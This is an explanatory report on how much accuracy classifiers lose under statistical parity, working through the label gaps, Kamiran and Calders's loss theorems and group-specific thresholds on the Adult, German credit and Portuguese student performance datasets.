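# The fairness–accuracy trade-off under statistical parity on the Adult, German credit and student performance datasets

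## What does it mean to trade accuracy for fairness in a classifier?

The fairness–accuracy trade-off is the loss of predictive accuracy that can follow when a designer requires a classifier to give favourable predictions to two groups of people at equal rates. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as good and bad credit risks, or pupils likely to pass and pupils likely to fail. If one group gets the favourable prediction less often than the other, the designer can force the two rates to be equal, but this usually makes more of the predictions wrong. Researchers have often measured this loss on public datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository, including Adult (US census records, used to predict high income), German credit (loan applicants) and student performance (pupils in Portuguese schools).

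### Accuracy and the majority baseline

A classifier learns from examples. Each example describes one person by attributes, such as age, education or savings, and has a label, the outcome to be predicted. The developer splits the examples into training data and test data. A learning algorithm searches the training data for a rule that links attributes to labels, and the developer then applies that rule to the test data. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the labels. Accuracy on the training data tends to overstate how well the rule predicts new examples, because the algorithm can partly memorise the examples it learned from.

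An accuracy figure means little unless we know how easy the task is. About a quarter of the people in Adult have the label "high income", so a program that predicts low income for everybody is right about 75% of the time. This is called the majority baseline. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015) reports an accuracy of 84.9% on Adult for logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of attributes into a probability. That is just under ten points above the baseline, which ignores every attribute. A fairness requirement could lower accuracy by roughly ten points at most, because predicting low income for everybody already treats all groups the same.

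Logistic regression and many other methods produce a score for each person, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a positive prediction. The threshold determines the acceptance rate, the share of all people who receive a positive prediction.

### Statistical parity

The protected attribute is the characteristic, such as sex or age, whose groups one wants to compare. Write S for it, w for the group that does better and b for the group that does worse. The positive outcome, written +, is the label or prediction that is good for the person: high income, good credit risk, a pass. Statistical parity, or demographic parity, is the requirement that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. With Ŷ for the prediction, there are two common ways to measure a departure from it:

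difference = P(Ŷ = + | S = w) − P(Ŷ = + | S = b)

ratio = P(Ŷ = + | S = b) / P(Ŷ = + | S = w)

Parity holds exactly when the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. In practice a small departure is usually acceptable, so *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) defines parity with a tolerance, the largest difference allowed.

The difference between acceptance rates and their ratio can rank the same situations differently. Acceptance rates of 10% and 5% differ by five percentage points, as do rates of 90% and 85%, but the ratio is 0.5 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) chose the difference because it can be read directly as a magnitude, but acknowledged that one could make a similar argument for the ratio.

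The ratio is familiar from US employment law, where the four-fifths rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The US Justice Department rejected the guidelines containing the rule as unconstitutional in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). By October 2026, the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

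### Ten applicants

The label gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the groups' rates of positive labels in a dataset, so it exists before anyone trains a classifier. The prediction gap is the same difference in a classifier's predictions, and it need not equal the label gap.

Kamiran and Calders use a made-up table of ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women got the job, so the label gap is 80% − 40% = 40 points and the ratio is 0.5, far below four-fifths. If this were a real employer's data, ten applicants would be too few to draw much of a conclusion from either number. The usual test statistic, the gap divided by its standard error, is about 1.3 here, below the value of about 1.9 needed for significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level with so few people. The EEOC text has a similar exception for differences that are based on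 small numbers and are not statistically significant.

The table also gives each applicant's highest degree, the type of job (board, healthcare or education) and whether the person is a native of the country. That is enough to write a few classifiers by hand and score them on the ten applicants. Testing on the same data is fine here because the aim is only to see how the quantities change.

| Rule | Men accepted | Women accepted | Prediction gap | Accuracy |
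|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every label | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 points | 100% |
| Accept all except applicants for education jobs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 60 points | 90% |
| Accept only applicants for board jobs | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 points | 80% |
| Accept only natives | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 points | 80% |
| Accept everybody | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 points | 60% |

The rule about education jobs does not use sex, but its prediction gap between men and women is 60 points, 1.5 times the label gap. Three of the women and none of the men applied for education jobs, so job type partly stands in for sex. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, and it is why deleting the protected attribute from the data often does not remove a gap. The rule that accepts only natives closes the gap between men and women but rejects every non-native applicant, so parity on one attribute does not guarantee parity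 on another.

The first row shows a hypothetical perfect classifier, which reproduces every label and is useful for deriving limits. Its prediction gap is 40 points, the same as the gap in the labels. To accept equal numbers of men and women, a designer would have to get at least two applicants wrong, for example by rejecting two successful men, or by rejecting one and accepting an unsuccessful woman. The labels in this table therefore limit any algorithm with a gap of zero to at most 80% accuracy.

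### Drawing a trade-off curve

On real data there are far too many possible rules to list, and the designer relies on a learning algorithm to search among them. The first step is to train a classifier without any fairness requirement and record its accuracy and its prediction gap. The designer then sets a tolerance somewhat below that gap, looks for the most accurate classifier that stays within it, and records the two numbers again. Tightening the constraint means lowering the tolerance, perhaps from 15 points to 10, then to 5, then to zero, with a new search each time. (Some methods for the search alter the training data, others the learning algorithm or the finished predictions.) Plotting the best accuracy at each size of prediction gap gives the trade-off curve. In symbols, with ε for the tolerance:

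A(ε) = the highest accuracy among classifiers whose prediction gap is at most ε in either direction

Lowering ε can only rule out classifiers, so A(ε) never rises as the constraint tightens, though it may well stay the same. If the unconstrained classifier has a gap of 8 points, imposing a tolerance of 10 points changes nothing because the classifier already satisfies it.

The four hand-written rules other than the perfect classifier give a crude example. At a tolerance of 60 points or more, the best choice is the education rule, with 90% accuracy. Any tighter tolerance excludes it, and the best remaining choice is the natives rule, with 80%, which is allowed even at a tolerance of zero. The curve therefore has a single drop of ten points and is otherwise flat. Curves from real experiments look smoother, but accuracy can appear to rise as the constraint tightens. This cannot happen on the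 data the algorithm used to make its choice, but published accuracy normally comes from test data, where it can happen by luck, and more easily when the test set is small.

Kamiran and Calders say that one classifier dominates another if it is at least as accurate and its gap is no larger, and that it strictly dominates if it is also better on at least one of the two. A classifier belongs on the curve only if no other classifier strictly dominates it. The natives rule strictly dominates the board rule because it has the same accuracy and a smaller gap, so nobody who cared only about accuracy and the gap would pick the board rule. Neither the natives rule nor the education rule dominates the other, so choosing between them means weighing ten points of accuracy against sixty points of gap.

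Their definition keeps the sign of the gap, so a classifier that favours women by ten points counts as having a lower gap than one at exact parity. They chose this deliberately to allow for users who want to go past parity and reverse the difference. Under a tolerance that applies in both directions, as in the formula above, a gap favouring women counts as just as bad as an equal gap favouring men.

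Points on such a plot are hard to compare when their acceptance rates differ. A developer can shrink almost any gap by raising the threshold until hardly anybody passes, since two groups with acceptance rates near zero cannot differ by much. Žliobaitė proposes dividing the gap by the largest one possible at the same acceptance rate. If π is the acceptance rate and α the share of people in the favoured group, the largest possible gap is the smaller of π/α and (1 − π)/(1 − α). For the ten applicants, with π = 0.6 and α = 0.5, it is 80 points, which would result from hiring all five men and one woman. The actual gap is 40 points, so the normalised gap is 0.5.

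This correction can reverse a conclusion about whether a classifier reduced the gap. On Adult, Žliobaitė trained naive Bayes, another standard method, with sex among the inputs. The gap was 13.5 points in the predictions, down from 19.9 in the labels. But the classifier accepted only 15.4% of people, while 24.7% have the positive label. As a share of the largest gap possible at each acceptance rate, the gap rose from 54.4% in the labels to 59.7% in the predictions. This is one reason to keep the acceptance rate near the share of positive labels in the data. Kamiran and Calders assume it stays there because, in practice, a bank can give only a limited number of loans and a university has a limited number of places.

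### Other definitions of fairness

Unlike statistical parity, some other fairness criteria take the true labels into account. Equal opportunity requires that, among people whose true label is positive, both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. Equalized odds also requires this among people whose true label is negative.

The perfect classifier makes no mistakes in either group, so it passes both of these tests on any dataset, however large the label gap. It fails statistical parity whenever the label gap is not zero. The natives rule achieves parity on the ten applicants but fails both tests, because it accepts both of the successful women and only three of the four successful men. Le Quy and colleagues say the main disadvantage of statistical parity is that it ignores the true labels, which is a serious objection if the labels are sound.

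Statistical parity is the criterion to use for studying how much accuracy is lost to fairness because it conflicts with the labels by a definite amount, the label gap. This gap can be computed before training a classifier, and it differs widely across the three datasets. Under equalized odds, a loss of accuracy would reflect only the imperfections of a particular classifier. Statistical parity is also among the oldest and most popular fairness measures, so there are more results to compare.

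### Where the problem came from, and what "discrimination" means in it

In early work from 2008, Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini introduced discrimination-aware data mining, a way to search records of past decisions for rules that put a protected group at a disadvantage. In 2009 Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders turned to prevention, asking how to learn a classifier from records that contain a gap between groups without repeating that gap in new decisions. This became known as discrimination-aware classification.

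In these papers, "discrimination" is a number. Kamiran and Calders define a dataset's discrimination as what this report calls the label gap, and a classifier's discrimination as its prediction gap. Their own examples show that a gap can have very different causes. In one, an employment bureau's records reflect years of favouring Caucasian men for senior posts. In another, researchers survey patients in different hospitals with ambiguous questions, and one researcher is quicker than the rest to record anxiety, so patients in the Eindhoven area appear more anxious than patients elsewhere. The second case involves no unfair treatment, but the formula would still give a gap.

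A gap is not a legal finding either. A US disparate-impact claim challenges an employment practice for its unequal effects, and the Office of Legal Counsel sets out three steps for such a claim. The claimant must first prove that the practice caused a disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the claimant must then identify an equally effective alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The 2026 opinion interprets all three steps in the employer's favour, but it does not amend the statute or abolish private claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). One can compute a gap from the attributes and labels in the three public datasets, but not the reason for it, and none of the datasets comes with the evidence these steps require.

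## What do the three datasets contain, and how large is the gap between groups in each?

On Adult, the rate of positive labels is almost 20 percentage points higher for men than for women. On German credit and the two student performance files, the gap between the sexes is 6 to 8 points, and in one of the student files it favours girls. Adult also has nearly 49,000 people, while the other files have at most 1,000 each, so chance affects Adult's gap much less.

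### Adult

Adult consists of answers to a US government survey. Barry Becker extracted the records from what the documentation calls the 1994 Census database, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated them to the UCI repository in 1996. The Census Bureau runs several surveys, so the exact source was unclear. *Retiring Adult* (2021) traced the data to the 1994 Annual Social and Economic Supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Ding, Hardt and colleagues, who wrote the paper, found exact matches in the survey's records for 13 of Adult's 15 columns and rebuilt a slightly larger version with 49,531 people.

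The original Adult dataset has 48,842 rows, one per person, with 14 attributes such as education, occupation and weekly working hours. The task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000 a year. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), Becker's filters included being over 16, having an adjusted gross income above $100 and working at least some hours, so the file does not represent all American adults. Two-thirds of the people in it are men (32,650, against 16,192 women). Sex is the usual protected attribute, though some researchers use race or age.

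In the original documentation, Kohavi and Becker give the share of people above $50,000 as 23.93%, which makes the majority baseline 76.07%. About 7% of the rows have at least one missing value. Many researchers delete these rows, which leaves 45,222 people and a baseline of 75.22%. Deleting them also widens the label gap from 19.5 points to 19.9. Some of the small differences between published figures for Adult come from this choice.

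The $50,000 cut-off matters more because it leaves very few women in Adult with the positive label. Ding and colleagues report that the median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A program that predicted low income for every woman would therefore be right about 89% of the time.

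The size of the gap depends on the income cut-off. The gap would be close to zero if the cut-off were a million dollars, which almost nobody of either sex would reach, or so low that nearly everybody passed it, so it must be largest somewhere in between. Ding and colleagues recovered the actual incomes and trained new classifiers at cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000. Statistical parity reduced accuracy significantly more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. The standard version of Adult may therefore understate how much accuracy would be lost to fairness with a cut-off at a more typical income.

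Adult is the most popular dataset in fairness research. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to 2021 and found it in 118 of them. They call its prediction task contrived because guessing someone's income from a census form has little practical use. They add that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, which puts errors into the labels. The data are also more than thirty years old.

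### German credit

German credit describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Hans Hofmann donated the data to UCI in 1994. Each loan has 20 attributes, including the state of the borrower's checking account, the size and length of the loan, savings and employment. The label is "good" if the borrower kept to the contract and "bad" otherwise. There are 700 good loans and 300 bad ones, so always predicting "good" gives a baseline accuracy of 70%.

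All 1,000 people in the German credit dataset received a loan, so it has no information about applicants the bank rejected. If the bank was stricter with one group than another, this could be hard to see in the data, because the people it approved from that group would be unusually safe borrowers. The dataset also includes far more bad loans than a random sample would, so the 30% figure overstates the bank's real rate of bad loans.

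The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) includes a table of costs, which most work on the fairness–accuracy trade-off does not use. The table sets the cost of accepting a bad customer at 5 and the cost of rejecting a good one at 1. On this scale, accepting all 1,000 people is right 70% of the time but costs 1,500, while rejecting them all is right 30% of the time and costs 700, so a bank that took these costs seriously would not choose its classifier by accuracy.

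Most fairness studies that use German credit compare women with men, but nobody can tell from the file which borrowers were women. A single column combines sex with marital status. The code list that UCI published in 1994 assigns each code to one sex, and researchers have used it to divide the borrowers into 310 women and 690 men. Ulrike Grömping, a statistician in Berlin, reported in 2019 that the list is wrong. The corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), shows that single men share a code with women who are not single. The 310 "women" are therefore a mixture of women and single men. The true gap between the sexes could be larger or smaller than the published one, or in the other direction.

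Among its other mistakes, the old list reverses the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers at this German bank appear to be German. Fabris and colleagues note that this error does not change any numerical result, because a learning algorithm uses the codes without their meanings. The sex error is worse because the comparison depends on knowing what the groups are.

The correction has spread slowly. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, left German credit out of their experiments for this reason, but *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still extracts men and women from the same column. An algorithm can equalise acceptance rates between any two sets of people, so such experiments still show how much accuracy is lost under parity when two groups differ by a certain amount, but they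 cannot support a conclusion about women and men.

Age does not have this problem, because the file gives it in years. The usual split, which Kamiran and Calders introduced in 2009, separates the 190 borrowers aged 25 or under from the 810 older ones. When a study reports results for both attributes, the results for age are more reliable.

### Student performance

The student data come from two Portuguese secondary schools, Gabriel Pereira and Mousinho da Silveira, in the school year 2005–2006. Paulo Cortez and Alice Silva collected them from school reports and questionnaires and published a study of them in 2008. There are two files, one for mathematics with 395 pupils and one for Portuguese with 649. Both have the same 33 columns, including parents' education, study time, absences, past failures and alcohol consumption.

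The last column is the final grade, from 0 to 20. Researchers usually turn it into a yes-or-no label by counting a grade of 10 or more as a pass. In mathematics, 265 pupils passed, so predicting a pass for every pupil is 67.1% accurate. In Portuguese, 549 passed and 100 failed, so the same baseline is 84.6% accurate, which leaves little room for improvement.

The two student performance files need separate treatment because the gap between boys and girls changes direction, and an average over both subjects would hide most of it. Boys did better in mathematics, where 132 of 187 passed, compared with 133 of 208 girls. Girls did better in Portuguese, where 333 of 383 passed, compared with 216 of 266 boys.

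Every experiment on these files also depends on whether the classifier may use the earlier grades. The columns G1 and G2 hold the grades from the first and second periods of the school year, and G3 is the final grade. The correlation between G2 and G3 is above 0.9, according to Le Quy and colleagues, so the predictions of a classifier with access to G2 will come close to those of the perfect classifier, and its prediction gap will probably be close to the label gap. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Student Performance* (2014) notes that prediction is harder without the earlier grades but much more useful. A school that wants to help struggling pupils would want to identify them before most of the year is over. Two accuracy figures for the student data are comparable only if both studies made the same choice about G1 and G2.

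Some studies use age as the protected attribute here too, comparing pupils aged 18 or over with younger ones. Legast and colleagues doubt that this makes sense, since older pupils are mostly in the class because they failed an earlier year, and few people would object to a prediction that takes past failures into account.

The survey by Le Quy and colleagues is a convenient source for all three datasets, but it has several misprints in the student figures. Its overview table gives 649 pupils for mathematics instead of 395. It also swaps the numbers of boys and girls, and inverts the ratio of passes to failures, as if most pupils had failed. Le Quy and colleagues also write that boys tend to get high scores in Portuguese, although girls pass more often, and swapped labels might explain that too.

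### The gaps side by side

The table gives the positive rates, the label gap in percentage points and the ratio. The last column shows the gap divided by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance between samples.

| Dataset | Groups | Positive rates | Label gap | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, all rows | Women, men | 10.9%, 30.4% | 19.5 | 0.36 | 55 |
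| Adult, complete rows only | Women, men | 11.4%, 31.2% | 19.9 | 0.36 | 53 |
| German credit | "Women", "men" (old code list) | 64.8%, 72.3% | 7.5 | 0.90 | 2.3 |
| German credit | 25 and under, older | 57.9%, 72.8% | 14.9 | 0.79 | 3.8 |
| Student, mathematics | Girls, boys | 63.9%, 70.6% | 6.6 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| Student, Portuguese | Girls, boys | 86.9%, 81.2% | 5.7 (girls ahead) | 0.93 | 1.9 |

The Adult rates for all rows follow from the gap and group sizes that Kamiran and Calders report, together with the overall share of 23.93%. For German credit, *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports 109 bad loans among the 310 "women" and 191 among the 690 "men".

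Adult looks even more different from the other datasets when the groups are compared by ratio. Men in Adult are almost three times as likely as women to have the positive label. Adult is far below the four-fifths threshold from US employment law, German credit by age is just below it, and the other three comparisons are well above it. But the ratio depends on which outcome is counted. Boys in the Portuguese file pass 0.93 times as often as girls, which is close to equal, but fail 1.44 times as often. The difference is 5.7 percentage points either way. This is a practical reason to use the difference rather than the ratio when most people in a dataset have the positive label, as in German credit and both student files.

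### Are the gaps real?

Each gap is exact for the people in its dataset. Among these 395 pupils, for example, boys passed mathematics more often than girls. The gap is uncertain only as an estimate for pupils in general, because a sample of this size would hardly ever show a gap of exactly zero even if boys and girls were equally likely to pass.

The standard error measures the size of these chance differences. If p₁ and p₂ are the positive rates in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people, then

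standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For German credit by sex, the first term is 0.648 × 0.352 / 310, or 0.00074, and the second is 0.723 × 0.277 / 690, or 0.00029. The square root of their sum, 0.00103, gives a standard error of 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The gap of 7.5 points is 2.3 times the standard error. The same calculation gives standard errors of 0.35 points for Adult, 4.7 for mathematics and 2.9 for Portuguese.

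By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant when it is at least about two standard errors from zero. If there were no underlying difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, about one time in six for the mathematics file, one in twenty for the Portuguese file and one in fifty for German credit by sex. For Adult, the probability is negligible.

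The gap between men and women in Adult is certainly not due to chance, and the gap between younger and older borrowers in German credit very probably is not either. The Portuguese gap is borderline. The mathematics gap could easily be due to chance, but the file is too small to show that girls and boys do equally well, since its data fit a true gap of 13 points as well as a gap of zero. In a dataset as large as Adult, a gap of 6.6 points would be about 19 standard errors from zero.

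The gap by sex in the German credit data is statistically significant by the usual test, so a researcher who didn't know about the coding error could report a significant difference between women and men. The test actually supports a difference between people with one code and people with the others. A standard error accounts only for chance, so it doesn't show whether the groups are wrong.

It also doesn't show how the records were chosen. Bad loans are overrepresented in German credit, which inflates the gaps, including the one for age. Suppose that only 5% of the bank's loans really went bad. Matching that share would mean counting each bad loan in the file as about an eighth of a good one, and the gap between younger and older borrowers would shrink from 15 points to just under 4. The student files cover only two schools, so even a much larger gap there would be weak evidence about pupils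 elsewhere in Portugal.

The trade-off depends first on the gap in the file, because parity conflicts with those labels whatever the gap in the wider population. But researchers usually score a classifier on only part of the file. If they keep a third of German credit for testing, the standard error of the gap by sex rises from 3.2 points to about 5.5. For mathematics it rises from 4.7 to about 8, which is larger than the gap itself. In a test set of that size, girls could well be ahead of boys, and a different random split could reverse the order.

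## Why does the cost in accuracy depend on the gap in the data?

A perfect classifier has the same gap as the data, so a designer can narrow it only by introducing mistakes, and closing a wider gap takes more mistakes. Kamiran and Calders showed that the accuracy lost is exactly proportional to the gap removed, and worked out the proportion. Real classifiers are already wrong about many people, so narrowing their gap usually loses less accuracy. The size of the loss depends on which predictions the designer changes.

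### What a perfect classifier loses

A dataset of n people has n_w in the favoured group and n_b in the other. Starting from a perfect classifier, only two kinds of mistake narrow the gap in acceptance rates. Rejecting someone in the favoured group who has a positive label lowers that group's acceptance rate by 1/n_w. Accepting someone in the other group who has a negative label raises that group's rate by 1/n_b. Any other mistake widens the gap, so a classifier that narrows it with as few mistakes as possible makes only these two kinds.

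Every mistake costs 1/n of accuracy, but a mistake in the smaller group narrows the gap by more, because each person there is a larger part of the group. A designer who is free to choose will therefore make all the mistakes in the smaller group. If it has m people, removing a gap of size Δ takes Δ × m mistakes, so

loss = (m/n) × Δ = smaller group's share × gap removed

This changes the acceptance rate, which a bank with a fixed number of loans cannot allow. The bank has to match each extra acceptance in one group with an extra rejection in the other. Such a pair costs 2/n of accuracy and narrows the gap by 1/n_w + 1/n_b, which equals n/(n_w × n_b). Dividing the cost by the narrowing gives

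loss = 2 × (n_w/n) × (n_b/n) × gap removed

These two formulas are Kamiran and Calders's Theorem 1. Keeping the acceptance rate fixed multiplies the loss by twice the larger group's share, so it adds no loss when the groups are equal in size. For the ten job applicants, both formulas give a loss of half of 40 points, or 20 points, which matches the two mistakes out of ten found earlier.

On Adult, women are the smaller group. Closing the 19.5-point gap by accepting more of them would mean wrongly predicting a high income for about 3,150 women, or 6.5% of the 48,842 people in the dataset. Closing it by rejecting more men would mean wrongly predicting a low income for more than 6,300 men. If the overall acceptance rate is fixed, the designer would have to accept about 2,100 more women and reject the same number of men, which would lower accuracy by 8.6 points.

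The table gives the accuracy loss at exact parity for each comparison, in percentage points, calculated from the counts of people rather than from rounded gaps.

| Dataset | Groups | Smaller group's share | Label gap | Loss, acceptance rate free | Loss, acceptance rate fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, all rows | Women, men | 33.2% | 19.5 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| German credit | "Women", "men" (old code list) | 31.0% | 7.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
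| German credit | 25 and under, older | 19.0% | 14.9 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Student, mathematics | Boys, girls | 47.3% | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Student, Portuguese | Boys, girls | 41.0% | 5.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Deleting the incomplete rows from Adult raises the 8.6 figure to 8.7 and leaves the 6.5 unchanged. In the smaller datasets, these losses amount to only about 23 people in German credit when borrowers are grouped by sex, 12 pupils in mathematics and 15 in Portuguese.

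A larger gap does not always mean a larger loss of accuracy. The age gap in German credit is twice the sex gap, but with a free acceptance rate, removing it lowers accuracy by only half a point more, because younger borrowers make up 19% of the dataset. The mathematics gap is slightly smaller than the sex gap in German credit, but removing it lowers accuracy more, because boys are nearly half the students.

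These figures are upper limits on accuracy under exact parity, 93.5% in the case of Adult. They cannot be used to predict how much accuracy a real classifier will lose, because one that is right 85% of the time is already well below that limit.

### When some predictions are already wrong

Reversing a wrong prediction corrects it. If a designer picks a prediction at random from a classifier with accuracy a and reverses it, the number of correct predictions falls by one with probability a and rises by one with probability 1 − a. The expected loss is therefore a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1, correct predictions instead of 1.

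The number of reversals needed to narrow the gap is the same as before, with the classifier's predictions in place of the labels. Kamiran and Calders's Theorem 2 therefore multiplies both formulas by the new factor:

expected loss = (2a − 1) × smaller group's share × gap removed

expected loss = (2a − 1) × 2 × (n_w/n) × (n_b/n) × gap removed

The gap here is the difference between groups in the classifier's predictions, not in the labels. The factor is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0.5 at 75% accuracy and 0 for random guessing.

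Žliobaitė's logistic regression on Adult, with sex among its inputs, was 84.9% accurate and had a prediction gap of 18.3 points. The factor is 0.698, so random reversals would lower accuracy by about 4.2 points if the acceptance rate can change and 5.6 if it is fixed. On German credit, a classifier with 75% accuracy and a gap of 7.5 points would lose 1.2 or 1.6 points, respectively. In a test set of 300 people, 1.2 points is three or four predictions.

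The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that the reversed predictions are right as often as the rest, which is not quite true on Adult. The way to narrow the gap there with the least loss of accuracy is to reverse predictions of low income for women, and these are right unusually often. Nearly 89% of the women do have low incomes, so even a classifier that picked women at random would be right in about 89% of its low-income predictions for them. Using that figure instead of 84.9% raises the expected loss from 4.2 points to 4.6, and a classifier that ranked women better than chance would lose more. Theorem 2 is therefore an approximation, and it applies to a designer who chooses at random which predictions to reverse.

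### Changing the least certain predictions first

A designer who has the classifier's scores can use them to choose whose predictions to reverse. If a score of 0.55 means a 55% probability of a positive label, rejecting a person with that score loses 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 correct predictions on average. Rejecting someone with a score of 0.95 loses 0.90. In general, reversing the prediction for a person with score p loses |2p − 1| correct predictions on average, so it makes sense to start with people whose scores are near 0.5.

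Imagine 100 men and 100 women, with 20 people at each of these scores:

| Group | Scores, 20 people at each |
|---|---|
| Men | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.20 |
| Women | 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everybody, the classifier accepts 80% of the men and 20% of the women, and its expected accuracy is 75%. The designer then narrows the gap between these acceptance rates step by step, each time making the change that reduces expected accuracy least.

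| Change | Men's threshold | Women's threshold | Prediction gap | Accuracy | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60 points | 75% | |
| Reject the men at 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 40 points | 74% | 1 point |
| Accept the women at 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 20 points | 72% | 2 points |
| Reject the men at 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 points | 68% | 4 points |

Each step removes 20 points of the gap, but the last step lowers accuracy four times as much as the first. Removing the whole gap lowers accuracy by 7 points. By Theorem 2, random reversals would lower it by 0.5 × 0.5 × 60, or 15 points.

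Kamiran and Calders expected this shape and looked for it on the census income data, using a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and naive Bayes. With all three, choosing whose predictions to reverse by score gave considerably better accuracy than choosing at random. They also expected the curve to straighten towards the end, when nearly all the remaining predictions are confident and reversing one almost always adds a mistake. A perfect classifier's line is straight from the start because all its predictions are confident.

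### The best thresholds

The procedure in the example amounts to giving each group its own threshold. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that no other kind of rule does better, provided the scores are the true probabilities. This is because, whatever share of a group is accepted, accepting its highest-scoring members gives the highest accuracy.

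It remains to decide how far to move each threshold. Let α be the favoured group's share of the population. Rejecting one more person from that group, with score p, costs 2p − 1 correct predictions and narrows the gap in proportion to 1/α. Accepting one more person from the other group, with score q, costs 1 − 2q and narrows the gap in proportion to 1/(1 − α). If one of these narrows the gap more cheaply than the other, the designer can save accuracy by doing more of it. At the best pair of thresholds the two prices are therefore equal:

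α(2p − 1) = (1 − α)(1 − 2q) = λ

Solving for p and q gives

threshold for the favoured group = 1/2 + λ/(2α)

threshold for the other group = 1/2 − λ/(2(1 − α))

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive thresholds of this form for any tolerance. They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the most powerful test at a given rate of false alarms. The designer starts at λ = 0, where both thresholds are 1/2, and raises λ until the gap is within the tolerance.

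λ is also the slope of the trade-off curve, the accuracy lost per point of gap removed. In the example it is 0.05, then 0.1, then 0.2. The smaller group's threshold always moves further, for the same reason that a perfect classifier makes its mistakes in the smaller group. On Adult, the women's threshold falls about twice as far as the men's rises. At a slope of 0.1, for instance, the thresholds would be 0.57 for men and 0.35 for women.

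The slope cannot exceed the smaller group's share while any gap remains. If women are the smaller group and λ reaches their share, their threshold is zero and the rule accepts all of them, so men cannot have a higher acceptance rate. If the favoured group is the smaller one, its threshold reaches 1 when λ reaches its share, and the rule accepts nobody from it. So the best curve is never steeper than the perfect classifier's line. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, prove a looser limit, the larger group's share, which is enough to bound a computer search for the right λ.

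Zeng and colleagues prove that the best curve always bends in this direction, so removing each further point of the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as removing the one before. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, had already shown the same for a broad class of fairness measures. The reason is that tossing a coin for each person to decide which of two classifiers to use gives a mixture whose accuracy and gap are midway between theirs. The best classifier with that gap must be at least as accurate as the mixture. This argument works for the difference between acceptance rates, but Menon and Williamson caution that their proof does not cover the ratio.

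Since the rule depends only on scores and groups, one can estimate the whole curve without using people's other attributes. Sharma and colleagues did this for Adult, with scores from a logistic regression. Their estimated error was lower than that of every other method they compared, except one that computes a different kind of lower limit. But a logistic regression only estimates the true probabilities, so the result may not be the best curve possible on Adult.

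*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) shows that choosing the best fair rule for imperfect scores raises the error rate by at most twice the average error in the scores. If the scores are off by 3 percentage points on average, the rule's error rate is at most 6 points higher than that of the best possible fair rule. This guarantee helps little on the student files, where the entire loss in accuracy is only about 3 points.

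*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) finds that the best rules still use a separate threshold for each group, but that under some fairness criteria they accept people *below* a threshold and so prefer those less likely to succeed.

### Classifiers that do not see the group

With separate thresholds, a man and a woman with the same score can receive different predictions because of their sex. Kamiran and Calders would rather avoid this, partly because an employer or bank may have to defend its decisions in court. One alternative is to use the protected attribute during training but withhold it from the finished classifier.

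Suppose a classifier cannot use group membership when it makes decisions, but accepts the same share of each group as the best pair of thresholds, one for each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that it is at most as accurate as those thresholds. It is usually less accurate because it has to favour attributes that are correlated with membership of the disadvantaged group, whether or not they are related to the label.

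They illustrate this with simulated hiring records. Employers had hired on work experience alone, and men averaged about 11 years of it and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had no effect on hiring. A classifier that had to bring men's and women's hiring rates close together without using sex as an input scored applicants higher for long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained classifier would have hired, and it helped some long-haired men.

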